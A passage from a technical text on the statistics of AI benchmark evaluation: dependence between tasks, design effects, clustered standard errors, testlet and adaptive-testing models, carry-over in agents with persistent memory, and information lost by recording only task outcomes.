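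This is the sandwich variance, applied to one system's ability instead of the task parameters. If the tasks are independent, the variance of the score equals $I(\theta)$ and the formula reduces to $1/I(\theta)$. If the residuals $x_j-P_j(\theta)$ on tasks $j$ and $k$ have correlation $\rho_{jk}$, the variance of the score is

$$\operatorname{Var}[S(\theta)]=\sum_j I_j(\theta)+\sum_{j\ne k}\rho_{jk}\sqrt{I_j(\theta)\,I_k(\theta)}.$$

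For $n$ equally informative tasks with mean residual correlation $\rho$, this gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{I(\theta)}.$$

Survey statisticians call the numerator the design effect, a term from Leslie Kish's work on samples drawn in groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites it as a reason to analyze results question by question instead of pooling repeated answers.

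A correlation too small to notice in any one pair of tasks can matter a great deal over a whole test. Suppose $\rho=0.02$. Two tasks that a system passes half the time would both be passed in 25.5% of runs instead of 25%. But on the 100-task test the design effect is 2.98, which cuts the effective information at ability 0 from 17.06 to about 5.7 and raises the standard error from 0.24 to 0.42. Fifty times as many tasks in the same mix would raise the effective information only to 8.4, and no number of them would raise it above 8.5, which is the average information per task divided by $\rho$. (These figures treat the 100 tasks as equally informative. Allowing for their differences changes 5.7 to 5.8 and 8.5 to 8.8.)

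The ceiling exists only if new tasks are as correlated with the old ones as the old ones are with each other. If tasks instead come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group and none between groups, the design effect stays at 2.8 no matter how many groups the evaluator adds, so the effective information grows in proportion to the number of groups.

### Dependence can add information

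An analyst who knows how results depend on each other can sometimes learn more from them than from independent results. Take two measurements with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. If only one of them rises one for one with ability and the other does not respond to it, together they supply 1.33 units of information, compared with 1 if they were independent. If both do, they also supply 1.33 units, compared with 2 if they were independent.

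The measurement that doesn't respond to ability is useful because it measures part of the noise in the other measurement. Subtracting half of the first measurement from the second leaves an estimate with variance 0.75, the inverse of the Fisher information, 1.33. In an AI evaluation, a trivial task in the same answer format as a hard one could serve this purpose. If the system fails both tasks, the format may be the reason.

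Between these extremes, dependence increases information if the weaker measurement responds to ability less than about 0.27 times as strongly as the other. Negative correlation increases information even when both respond equally. At a correlation of −0.5, the pair would supply 4 units. *Accounting for Local Dependence with the Rasch Model* discusses a "paradox of information increase" for tests in which the answer to a later question depends on the answer to an earlier one.

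When both measurements respond equally, the ordinary estimate is their average. Its variance of 0.75 is the smallest possible, but the reported variance of 0.5 is too low. When only one responds, the ordinary estimate uses that one alone. Its variance is correctly reported as 1, but using both measurements could reduce it to 0.75.

### The misspecified Cramér–Rao bound

The ordinary Cramér–Rao bound assumes that the response model is correct. When the model is wrong, there may be no true $\theta$ in the usual sense. Maximum likelihood then converges to the pseudo-true value $\theta_*$, which minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution $p$ and the assumed response model $f$. This divergence is the average of $\log p(x)-\log f(x;\theta)$ over results from the true distribution. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (Fortunati, Gini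 and colleagues, 2017) traces this result to work by Peter Huber, Hirotugu Akaike and Halbert White between 1967 and 1982.

For the logistic response model, setting the derivative of this average to zero gives

$$\sum_j a_j\,[\pi_j-P_j(\theta_*)]=0,$$

where $\pi_j$ is the true probability that the system passes task $j$. The equation contains no correlations. If the response model has every individual pass probability right, dependence changes the variance of the estimate but not the value it aims at.

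The misspecified Cramér–Rao bound, which Quang Vuong derived in 1986, concerns errors around $\theta_*$. For one parameter it is

$$\frac{B(\theta_*)}{A(\theta_*)^2},$$

where $A$ is the average curvature of the assumed log-likelihood with the sign reversed, $B$ is the average square of the assumed score, and the true distribution supplies both averages. This is the sandwich variance again. To get the mean squared error around some other value, such as the ability the evaluator wanted to measure, Fortunati and colleagues add the squared distance between that value and $\theta_*$.

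That distance can be much larger than the bound. Suppose a system of ability 1 takes the 100-task test, but a formatting fault makes it fail all twenty tasks of difficulty 0 every time. It then passes 52 tasks on average instead of 67, so $\theta_*$ is about 0.12. The misspecified bound gives a standard error of 0.20, smaller than the usual 0.24, because the twenty certain failures add no randomness. The root mean squared error relative to the true ability of 1 is 0.90.

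Fortunati and colleagues present the bound as a limit for every estimator that is unbiased for $\theta_*$. *Revisiting the Misspecified Cramér-Rao Bound* (Khatib, Harel and colleagues, 2026) disproves this with an example. Ten measurements have the same mean. The first has variance 0.01 and the other nine have variance 1, but the analyst assumes that all ten have variance 1. The misspecified bound is 0.090, the variance of the plain average. But the first measurement alone is unbiased and has variance 0.01. Someone who knew the true variances could achieve a variance of 0.0092.

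Khatib and colleagues rederive the bound for an explicitly defined, narrower class of estimators. They prove that if any estimator in the class attains the bound, maximum likelihood under the assumed model does too. An evaluator can therefore use the bound to judge how well the ordinary estimate can do, but not whether a response model that includes the dependence could do better.

### Family effects as missing data

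The simplest way to include dependence is to let each family of related tasks have its own effect. Suppose a system's measurement on task $j$ of a family is

$$y_j=\theta+u+\varepsilon_j,$$

where $u$ is the system's extra strength or weakness on that family, with variance 0.5, and $\varepsilon_j$ is independent noise with variance 4. One such measurement without the family effect supplies 0.25 units of information, the same as a well-matched task of discrimination 1.

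If the evaluator knew $u$, ten tasks from the family would supply 2.5 units of information about $\theta$. Because $u$ is missing data, the average of the ten measurements has variance $0.5+4/10=0.9$, so the observed information is $1/0.9=1.11$. The missing-information identity gives the same result by subtraction. With $\theta$ fixed, the variance of $u$ given the ten measurements is 0.222. The complete-data score changes by 2.5 for each unit of $u$, so the missing information is $2.5^2\times0.222=1.39$, or 56% of the complete-data information, and $2.5-1.39=1.11$. Even unlimited tasks from this family would supply no more than 2 units.

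For a fixed number of tasks, precision therefore depends on how many families they come from. The table shows this for 100 tasks, which would supply 25 units of information if the family effects were known.

| Families | Tasks in each | Information | Smallest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 22.2 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 2 | 20.0 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 5 | 15.4 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 11.1 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 | 0.73 |

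The same variances determine each family's weight in the estimate. A family of ten tasks should get five times the weight of a single task, rather than ten times. METR divides the weight of each task by the square root of its family's size, so a family of ten counts about 3.2 times as much as a family of one. This method is a reasonable compromise when the evaluator doesn't know the variances.

### Testlet models

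Psychometricians call a group of questions with a shared passage or setting a testlet. A testlet model adds the family effect to the logistic curve:

$$P_j(\theta,u_f)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta+u_f-b_j)}},$$

where $u_f$ is the examinee's effect for family $f$. The likelihood of an ability then averages over the family effects. Given $\theta$, the families are independent, so this takes one one-dimensional integral for each family instead of a single integral over all the effects together. With 79 families and 21 quadrature points, software evaluates 1,659 points for each ability rather than $21^{79}$.

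The bifactor model is more flexible because it lets each task have separate discriminations for general ability and the family effect. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used such a model for six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models, with each benchmark as a family. It also adjusted for who submitted each system and how its developers had tuned it. The resulting ranking by general ability had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the published leaderboard, but only one system from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

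An analyst can also keep the ordinary estimates and correct only the information. Treating questions on the same passage as independent usually overstates their information, so in 2000 researchers studying the reading tests of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US survey of school pupils, developed a general adjustment factor for clusters of two or more questions. For two equally informative questions with a residual correlation of 0.3, the sandwich formula gives a factor of $1/1.3$, which reduces the information by 23%.

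Leaving out the correction also makes a test look more reliable than it is. Baghaei (2008), in *Local Dependency and Rasch Measures*, points out that differences in the ability estimates may disappear once testers convert the estimates to a coarser reporting scale, but the reliability remains artificially high and examinees near a pass mark are still affected.

Family effects can be shared by all systems or specific to one. The response model that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's data includes only shared effects. A family can be unusually hard for its human completion time, but this extra difficulty is the same for all 26 systems. Claude Opus 4.6's unusually good results on RE-Bench suggest that system-specific effects also exist.

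### Clustered standard errors

To compute the sandwich variance, the analyst has to estimate the variance of the score from a single row of results. A clustered standard error does this by adding up the contributions $a_j[x_j-P_j(\hat\theta)]$ within each family, squaring each family's total, and summing the squares. The contributions can't all be added together before squaring, because their total is zero at the estimate by definition. This method allows any dependence within families but assumes none between them.

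*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the same idea to the percentage of questions a system answers correctly. The results are for Anthropic's language models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has each mathematics problem in several languages. The table compares the clustered standard errors with the ordinary ones. The last column shows the within-group correlation that would produce the ratio of the two if all groups were the same size.

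| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error divided by ordinary error | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |

On DROP, correlations between questions reduce the precision of 9,622 questions to about that of 1,000 independent ones. Some of this correlation would not remain as residual correlation in a response model. For example, ten translations of a hard problem get similar results partly because all ten are hard, and a response model with accurate difficulties already accounts for that.

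Clustered standard errors are reliable only with many groups. With $C$ equally informative families, the estimated variance is too small by a fraction $1/C$ on average, because the family totals must sum to zero, and it is also noisy. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups and warns that with 11 to 20, tests designed to give 5% false positives may give 8–12%. METR's 79 task families exceed that minimum, but far fewer of them contain tasks near the ability of the strongest systems, where most of the information is.

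*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested clustered intervals on simulated benchmarks in which accuracy varied between groups of questions. The intervals failed on small benchmarks, and a Bayesian response model that included the groups did better. Both methods still depend on the analyst grouping the questions correctly. If two passages treated as unrelated come from the same book, neither method accounts for the connection.

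### Estimates from response matrices

When analysts don't know how the tasks are grouped, they look for dependence in the residuals. Yen's $Q_3$ is the correlation, across systems, between the residuals on two tasks after fitting the response model. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calculated it for five benchmarks, each calibrated on between 3,467 and 4,680 language models. In the table, the share of pairs is based on an adjusted $Q_3$, which subtracts the overall average. The last two columns give the design effect, assuming the residual correlation equals the mean $Q_3$.

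| Benchmark | Tasks | Mean $Q_3$ | Pairs above 0.20 | Design effect, 50 tasks | Design effect, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 0.004 | 1.0% | 1.2 | 23 |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 0.007 | 0.8% | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 0.011 | 2.1% | 1.5 | 7.9 |
| ARC | 839 | 0.011 | 1.1% | 1.5 | 10 |

Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well, and attribute the few high correlations to shared templates or overlapping topics. Their conclusion is reasonable for their adaptive tests, which use 30 to 89 tasks. But even in these tests, a design effect of 1.5 makes the real standard error about 24% larger than the calculated one, so a test that stops at a target precision stops too early. In the full benchmarks, which have more tasks, a mean correlation of 0.01 is large enough to matter.

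The mean $Q_3$ is also a poor guide to dependence that all the tasks share. Fitting an ability to each system makes its weighted residuals sum to about zero, which pushes the average correlation toward $-1/(n-1)$ whatever the true dependence. If a prompt template helps a system on every task, the fitted ability rises and the residuals show nothing unusual. Detecting this dependence requires repeated tests under different conditions.

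Even the average correlation is difficult to estimate, as shown by the results of 70 language models on about 1,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics. One method averages the residual correlations, with or without giving more weight to informative problems. Another measures how fast precision improves as the number of problems rises, then finds the $\rho$ for which the design-effect formula best matches that rate.

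| Method | Estimated $\rho$ | Independent problems equivalent to 1,000 | Equivalent to an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation, wrong bias correction | 0.0391 | 25 | 26 |
| Average correlation, corrected | 0.0019 | 345 | 518 |
| Average weighted by information | 0.0013 | 435 | 746 |
| Growth of precision | 0.0008 | 556 | 1,263 |

The first estimate was wrong because the correction used the number of language models instead of the number of problems. The other three estimates differ by more than a factor of two. Precision improved roughly as the formula predicts, which supports its general form. Evaluators would most like to know $\rho$ before they write a thousand problems, but a random subset of 200 gave an estimate of $0.0015\pm0.0010$. Reducing that error would require results from more systems.

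The calculation assumes that all problems are equally informative, which is false, and that the correlation between two problems is unrelated to how informative they are. A more serious assumption is that correlations across 70 different systems can be used in place of correlations across repeated runs of one system. Two geometry problems may have correlated residuals because some systems are better at geometry than others, even if a single system's answers to them in separate conversations are independent.

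Hardy and colleagues looked for dependence between pairs of tasks instead of in averages. Using more than 4,000 entries from the leaderboard, they repeatedly sampled tasks and fitted six structures, from a single general ability to a bifactor model with correlated benchmark factors. They then tested whether allowing an extra correlation between each pair of tasks improved the fit. Some dependence remained under all six structures. The more flexible structures also fitted well after Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned tasks to benchmarks, so a task's benchmark captures only part of what the task shares with others.

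This is consistent with the low $Q_3$ averages, because the average can be near zero even if a small share of pairs is strongly dependent, and because even weak dependence is detectable with thousands of systems. However, many of these systems are variants of the same base models, so the evidence for any one pair looks stronger than it is.

### Prompts with similar wording

Tasks can also be grouped by the similarity of their text. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) converted prompts into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It measured clustering with the Hopkins statistic, which is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and near 1 for tight clusters. Across all 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, the statistic ranged from 0.61 for HarmBench's copyright prompts to 0.90 for MMLU's world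 history questions.

The more important test used the results themselves, because similar wording doesn't prove that results depend on each other. Llewellyn and colleagues ran two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, 25 times on each prompt in four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool for finding security weaknesses. Their Bayesian response model groups similar prompts, gives each group one success probability, and estimates the number of groups from the data. It predicted results on held-out prompts with 4–73% less error than response models without groups. The attack sets had 1.3 to 5.6 times as many prompts as independent groups.

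Grouping also changed the estimates themselves, because each group counts equally however many prompts it contains. For Mamba-2.8B on attacks that use terminal control codes, the plain success rate was 0.31 (interval 0.22 to 0.40), while the grouped estimate was 0.26 (interval 0.24 to 0.28). The grouped interval is narrower, despite there being fewer independent groups than prompts, because the grouped model averages over the groups in the benchmark and treats them as the only groups of interest. An interval for kinds of attack not in the benchmark would have to be wider.

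### Repeated runs of the same task

Results from repeated runs of one system on the same task are also dependent. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, 83% of the sets of runs by one system on one task either all passed or all failed. If the runs were independent and had the pass probabilities from METR's fitted curves, only about 60% of the sets would do so.

Part of the excess arises because the curves predict success from human time alone. If a task is much harder than its human time suggests, a system will fail it on every run while the curve predicts a mix of passes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian therefore give each task its own difficulty and model the remaining variation as a correlation $\rho$ between runs on the same task. A system's pass probability on a task follows a beta distribution around the value predicted from the system's ability and the task's difficulty, and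 the runs are independent given that probability.

Under this response model, the average of $m$ runs has variance

$$P(1-P)\,\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}.$$

If a system's chance of success is $P=0.5$ and the correlation between its runs of a task is $\rho=0.5$, six runs all succeed or all fail 45% of the time, compared with 3% if they were independent. The six runs provide as much information as 1.7 independent runs. However many runs there are, they can't provide more information than $1/\rho$ independent runs, which is two here. The fit therefore gives less weight to each run when a system has attempted a task many times.

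Miller reaches the same formula from a different starting point. If pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the correlation between runs on one question is $1/3$. Asking every question twice then cuts the variance of the average by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises averaging the runs on each question first and calculating the standard error from those averages, because pooling all the runs as if they were independent gives the wrong standard error.

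### These tasks or a wider population

Jo and Wilson say that generative models make independent errors across questions. This seems to contradict most of this evidence, but it is largely right for a fixed set of tasks. If a language model answers each question in a separate conversation, with fresh randomness each time, the results are independent given its pass probability on each question. A misunderstanding that affects ten related questions lowers the pass probability on each, but it doesn't make the chance errors on those questions correlated.

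The misunderstanding causes correlated error when the evaluator wants to generalize beyond those questions, because a different test might have drawn questions that avoid it. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) likewise argues that the need for clustered standard errors depends on the study's design, including how the researchers selected the groups, and not just on whether results within a group are correlated.

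For the 100 tasks in ten families from the earlier table, the standard error depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. It is 0.20 for the system's average performance on these ten families, because the family effects are part of that average. It rises to 0.30 for ability across a wider population of families, because the family effects then count as error. Running the same tasks again can reduce the 0.20, but not the part of the 0.30 that comes from the family effects.

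Even the ordinary standard error can be too large for a rerun of the same tasks. Suppose the response model predicts a 50% chance of passing each of 20 tasks, but the system always passes the same ten and fails the rest. Under the model, the number of passes has a standard deviation of 2.2, but the actual number is ten every time.

Miller explicitly chooses the wider target, treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an imaginary, infinite population. Real benchmarks are rarely random samples, so this population may be hard to describe. Nguyen and Fithian show that the weights also imply a choice of target. Weighting every task equally measures performance on a randomly chosen task, while weighting every family equally measures performance on a task from a randomly chosen family. They tested their predictions under both schemes and under METR's square-root compromise.

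The standard error of a comparison between systems also depends on the target. Suppose two systems take the same 100 tasks in ten families. If each family is harder or easier by the same amount for both systems, the family effects cancel and the standard error of the difference in ability is 0.28. If the systems have independent strengths and weaknesses across families, these effects do not cancel and the standard error is 0.42. In the second case, an evaluator can still use 0.28 to judge which system is better on these ten families, but needs 0.42 to judge which is better at such work in general.

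## When earlier answers affect later tasks

Results can depend on each other because of a test's order as well as its content. An evaluator may choose each task based on earlier answers. A system may remember earlier tasks, and an agent (a system that works through a task in many steps) may never reach later steps if it fails an early one.

### The likelihood of a sequence

Number the tasks in the order the system takes them. Let $H_j$ be the record before task $j$, which contains the earlier tasks and their results. The probability of the whole record is a product of conditional probabilities:

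$$L(\theta)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}p(x_j\mid H_j;\theta).$$

This is true of any sequence, dependent or not. Local independence is the special case where the earlier results don't affect the probability of passing task $j$.

The score is the sum of the terms $S_j$, the derivatives of $\log p(x_j\mid H_j;\theta)$. At the true ability, $S_j$ averages zero for every possible history $H_j$. The history already determines the score terms of all earlier tasks, so the product of $S_j$ and any earlier term also averages zero. The terms are therefore uncorrelated even if the results are dependent, and their variances add:

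$$I(\theta)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}E\big[\operatorname{Var}(S_j\mid H_j)\big].$$

The information in a sequence, $I(\theta)$, is the sum of the expected conditional information from each task. The proof of the Cramér–Rao bound uses only the probability of the complete record, so the bound is still $1/I(\theta)$.

### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test gives each system tasks close to its current ability estimate. The record then includes the evaluator's choice of task, $d_j$, and each step contributes two factors to the likelihood:

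$$p(d_j\mid H_j)\;p(x_j\mid d_j,H_j;\theta).$$

If the choice of task depends on ability only through the recorded results, the first factor doesn't contain $\theta$ and drops out of the score. *Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?* (Mislevy and Chang, 1998) shows that the remaining factors form the same product over tasks as in a fixed test. The evaluator can therefore use the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate. The argument fails if the evaluator chooses tasks using results missing from the record, for example by rerunning failed tasks and keeping only the last attempt.

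Other statistics do need a correction. In the terms of *Adjusted Residuals for Evaluating Conditional Independence in IRT Models* (van Rijn, Ali and colleagues, 2023), the unattempted tasks are missing at random but not completely at random. Suppose a system gets a harder second task if it passes the first and an easier one if it fails. Every system that attempted the harder task must then have passed the first. This pattern comes from the test design, but an ordinary check for residual dependence can wrongly flag it as a fault in the response model.

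Adaptive selection can make many tasks unnecessary. At ability 0, 69 perfectly matched tasks of discrimination 1 supply as much information as the 100-task test, and 15 such tasks are enough at ability 4. But selection can't make up for a shortage of hard tasks. For a system of ability 6, no selection rule can get more information from the original 100 tasks than giving all of them would.

### When the normal approximation holds

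Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models*, prove that under certain conditions the estimate from an adaptive test is close to normal, a result the Cramér–Rao bound doesn't guarantee. They start with the one-parameter response model and an unlimited supply of tasks of every difficulty. If each new task has a difficulty equal to the current estimate, the estimate converges to the true ability, and its variance approaches $4/n$, the value for $n$ perfectly matched tasks. With a limited set of difficulties, the variance instead approaches the inverse of the information from the tasks used.

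The two-parameter version needs two further conditions. All discriminations must lie between fixed positive limits, and the sum of their squares must grow predictably. Chang and Ying show that without an upper limit, an unlucky run of early failures can leave the estimate more than one unit too low forever. In their example, the discrimination of task $j$ is $j^3$, and each later pass raises the estimate by too little to correct the error. Without a lower limit, the total information can stay bounded however long the test is. If the discrimination is $1/j$, the total never exceeds 0.41, so the standard error stays above 1.5.

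These results support saving the most discriminating tasks for late in the test, when the ability estimate is already close to the true value. Always choosing the task with the most calculated information uses them early, and it also tends to select tasks whose discrimination the calibration overestimated.

### Early stopping

The theorems of Chang and Ying cover tests whose length is fixed in advance, as that length grows. Many adaptive tests instead stop when the results meet some criterion. The decision to stop depends only on the record, so it drops out of the likelihood too, and the information becomes the expected total up to the stopping point. But stopping this way can bias the estimate. If a system has an even chance of passing each task and the test ends at the first failure, the share of tasks passed averages 31%, not 50%.

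Stopping at a target standard error is usually much safer, because matched tasks supply almost the same information whatever the results. It can still cause bias when the test has too few hard tasks. Suppose the hardest available tasks have difficulty 2 and the target standard error is 0.5. Reaching that target takes 16 of these tasks if the estimate stays near 2, but 89 if it stays near 5. If a strong system fails a few early tasks by bad luck, the test may therefore stop while the estimate is too low, with a standard error that looks acceptable.

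### Fluid Benchmarking

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested adaptive selection on six language models during training. They fitted a two-parameter response model to each of six benchmarks, using the results of 102 other language models. They evaluated between 61 and 94 saved versions of each model, always choosing the task with the most information at the current ability estimate.

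The table separates the effect of the response model from that of adaptive selection. Rank distance measures how poorly results on one benchmark predict a model's rank on another benchmark for the same capability. Variation measures how much a model's results fluctuate between successive saved versions, relative to its overall improvement. Lower values are better for both.

| Method | Rank distance, 50 tasks | Variation, 50 tasks | Rank distance, 500 tasks | Variation, 500 tasks |
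|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tasks, percentage correct | 15.2 | 19.1 | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| Random tasks, ability estimate | 11.1 | 15.7 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive tasks, ability estimate | 8.8 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 4.9 |

The response model accounts for most of the improvement in prediction, while adaptive selection accounts for most of the reduction in noise, as the information formula implies. On MMLU, the adaptive method had better validity and less variation than random selection did with fifty times as many tasks. When Hofmann and colleagues ended each test on another benchmark at a target standard error, one model needed about 20 tasks early in training and more than 80 midway through.

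The method is weakest for a system stronger than all those used in the calibration. Hofmann and colleagues explain that tasks no calibrating model solved all get the same maximum difficulty. A new frontier system soon reaches these tasks, and the response model provides no way to rank them by difficulty.

An adaptive test also needs a different summary from a fixed one. It aims for tasks that each system has an even chance of passing, so strong and weak systems may both pass about half. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) warns that the raw pass rate on the chosen tasks may not match the full pass rate, so it estimates the full rate from the response model. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of shorter benchmarks, adds that different systems take different tests, which makes direct comparison and replication harder.

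### Adaptive tests with graded results

Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended adaptive testing to summaries, translations and other outputs graded between 0 and 1. Their response model treats the grade as normally distributed with mean $\mu=1/(1+e^{-(\theta-b_j)})$ and variance $v\mu(1-\mu)$, where $v$ measures noise. They use $\mu(1-\mu)/v$ as the information from one task. In their data $v$ was typically about 0.1, so a grade gave about ten times as much information as a pass-or-fail result with discrimination 1.

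They had complete results for 21 language models on five data sets, with nine combinations of data set and grading method. In each of five rounds, they calibrated on 17 models and ranked the other four. Their method stops testing a pair of models once their order is established with 95% confidence, and gives priority to running the cheaper model while the order is still uncertain. It used 2% of the tasks. The rank correlation with the full results (Kendall's τ) was 0.75, compared with 0.62 for randomly chosen tasks at the same cost.

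Much of that gain doesn't require adaptation, since a fixed set of the most discriminating tasks reached a correlation of 0.71. The adaptive method was more robust when the tested models came from new families, with a correlation of 0.76 against 0.63 for the fixed set. Stopping early used 32% fewer tasks than giving all four models the same number, but lowered the correlation by 0.03. The 2% also excludes calibration, so the method reduces total work only after about 70 model evaluations.

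Of the pairs the method ordered confidently, it got 99% right, but it called 51% of pairs ties, while full testing found only 26%. Balkır and colleagues note that comparing several pairs raises the chance of at least one error, to about 18% for five equally able models. Checking a single pair repeatedly has a similar effect. An ordinary 5% test applied at ten equally spaced points would wrongly separate two equal systems about 19% of the time. A Bayesian probability doesn't need correcting for repeated checks if its prior and response model are right, because the stopping rule doesn't change the likelihood.

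### A carry-over term

The choice of task leaves a system's chance of passing any given task unchanged. Memory can alter that chance. The simplest way to include this effect is to add a term to the logistic curve:

$$P_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b_j+\gamma z_j)}}.$$

Here $z_j$ is a number known from the history, such as how many tasks the system has already attempted, and $\gamma$ is the carry-over per unit of $z_j$. A positive $\gamma$ means the system improves during the test, and a negative $\gamma$ means it gets worse.

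Suppose a system starts with ability 0, takes the 100-task test in random order, and gains 0.01 units of ability with each task. An evaluator who ignores the gain will get an estimate of about 0.5 on average, which is roughly the system's ability halfway through. This overestimates its starting ability by about twice the standard error of 0.24. Adding more tasks would reduce the standard error but increase the bias.

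Estimating $\gamma$ removes the bias but costs information. The fraction lost is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j w_jz_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j\,\sum_j w_jz_j^2},\qquad w_j=P_j(1-P_j).$$

In this example, extrapolating back to the start of the test loses about 75% of the information about starting ability and doubles the standard error to 0.48. The evaluator could instead report ability at the middle of the test, by measuring $z_j$ from there. The positive and negative values of $z_j$ then nearly cancel, so estimating $\gamma$ loses almost no information about ability at that point.

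Carry-over can also depend on earlier results. *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) cites a modified Rasch model in which the answer to one question affects the chance of answering a later one correctly. Suppose a system of ability 0 takes many tasks of difficulty 0, and each pass raises its ability by 1 for the next task only. It passes 65% of them in the long run, and an evaluator who ignores the carry-over estimates its ability as 0.62. If the evaluator doesn't know the size of the increase, $\gamma$, only the tasks that follow a failure provide information about the system's ability without carry-over, and the evaluator loses 59% of the information.

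An evaluator can't estimate $\gamma$ if every system takes the tasks in the same order and the task difficulties are unknown. A late task may have a high pass rate because it is easy or because the systems have learned from earlier tasks. The evaluator can separate these explanations by shuffling the order or by running the same tasks with and without memory.

### Agents that keep their memory

In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) ran the second kind of experiment. Agents attempted tasks from GAIA2, which tests personal assistants, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair. The agents did each task both in a fresh session and in a session of up to 40 tasks, where conversation history and files carried over. The researchers repeated both conditions several times.

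Averaged over three sets of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate stayed within 1.7 percentage points of its fresh-session rate, and GPT-5.4's within 0.3. DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell by 5.9 points. In a one-parameter response model with discrimination 1, that corresponds to a drop in ability of at least 0.24 units, which is as large as the standard error of the 100-task test. Because the effect differs between systems, it would be wrong to apply the same correction to all of them.

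Carry-over can also occur when the average is stable. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4's average changed by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points. Its success on a given task depended more on what had happened earlier in the session. In one GAIA2 session, an agent wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts, then reused it on later tasks. Runs using scripts with fixed limits like this succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 87% for runs using scripts that checked they had retrieved everything. This comparison is observational, so the scripts may not explain the whole difference.

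Tasks in one session share a history, so the session is the independent unit. Froger and colleagues correctly resampled whole sequences to get their intervals. But they had only 20 sequences for GAIA2 and 11 for SWE-Bench Pro, which are small samples for a clustered interval.

Task order can reverse the apparent effect of memory. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested two methods that let web-browsing agents write notes for later tasks. In the usual order of one benchmark, which runs roughly from easy to hard, one method raised the success rate by 1.5 percentage points, a gain that could be due to chance. In shuffled orders, the agent did 4.5 points worse than without memory. The standard deviation between runs increased in 17 of 24 comparisons. Each standard deviation came from only three runs, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any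 single comparison.

Gains from extra attempts can also look like learning. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), an agent that updated its memory and had up to four attempts solved 53 of 87 tasks, 26 percentage points more than with one attempt. But this was only 2.3 points more than with four attempts and the original memory, with seven tasks gained and five lost.

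### Recording only the end of a task

An agent's run is itself a sequence of steps, and it has a stopping rule if the first failed step ends the run. Suppose a task has $k$ steps, each of which succeeds independently with probability $p$. The unknown parameter is the logit of $p$, $\log[p/(1-p)]$.

If the evaluator records every step, each attempted step supplies $p(1-p)$ units of information. The expected number of attempted steps is $(1-p^k)/(1-p)$, so the total is

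$$p(1-p^k).$$

If the evaluator records only whether the whole task succeeded, the result is a single pass or failure with probability $p^k$. Its information is

$$\frac{k^2p^k(1-p)^2}{1-p^k}.$$

The table compares the two for ten steps.

| Chance of success per step | Chance of finishing | Information from all steps | Information from the end result | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.1% |
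| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.586 | 0.535 | 9% |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.714 | 0.481 | 33% |
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.024 | 95% |

The missing data point is the step at which a failed run went wrong. When $p$ is 0.99, a failure is about equally likely at any step, so knowing the step adds almost no information about $p$. When $p$ is 0.5, nearly every run fails, and without step records, an agent that usually fails at the first step looks the same as one that usually gets halfway. Step records therefore help most with tasks that are too hard for the agent.

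A person or program could also correct each failed step and let the agent continue. All ten steps would then count, and the information would rise to 0.90 at $p=0.9$ and 2.5 at $p=0.5$. This works only if the correction leaves the later steps as hard as they would have been after a success.

### Failure rates within METR's tasks

The calculation assumes that every step is equally risky. Some analysts have tried to test this with METR's time horizons by treating an agent's failure like a death in survival analysis. The hazard is the rate of failure at a given point among runs that have not yet failed. Several fits suggested that the hazard falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve can't show that the hazard falls.

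The reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. Even if every task has a constant hazard, the tasks that agents still complete at long lengths are mostly those with low hazards, so the combined curve looks as if the hazard falls. Zhao gives a task of human length $t$ the success probability

$$e^{-Z(t/s)^\kappa},$$

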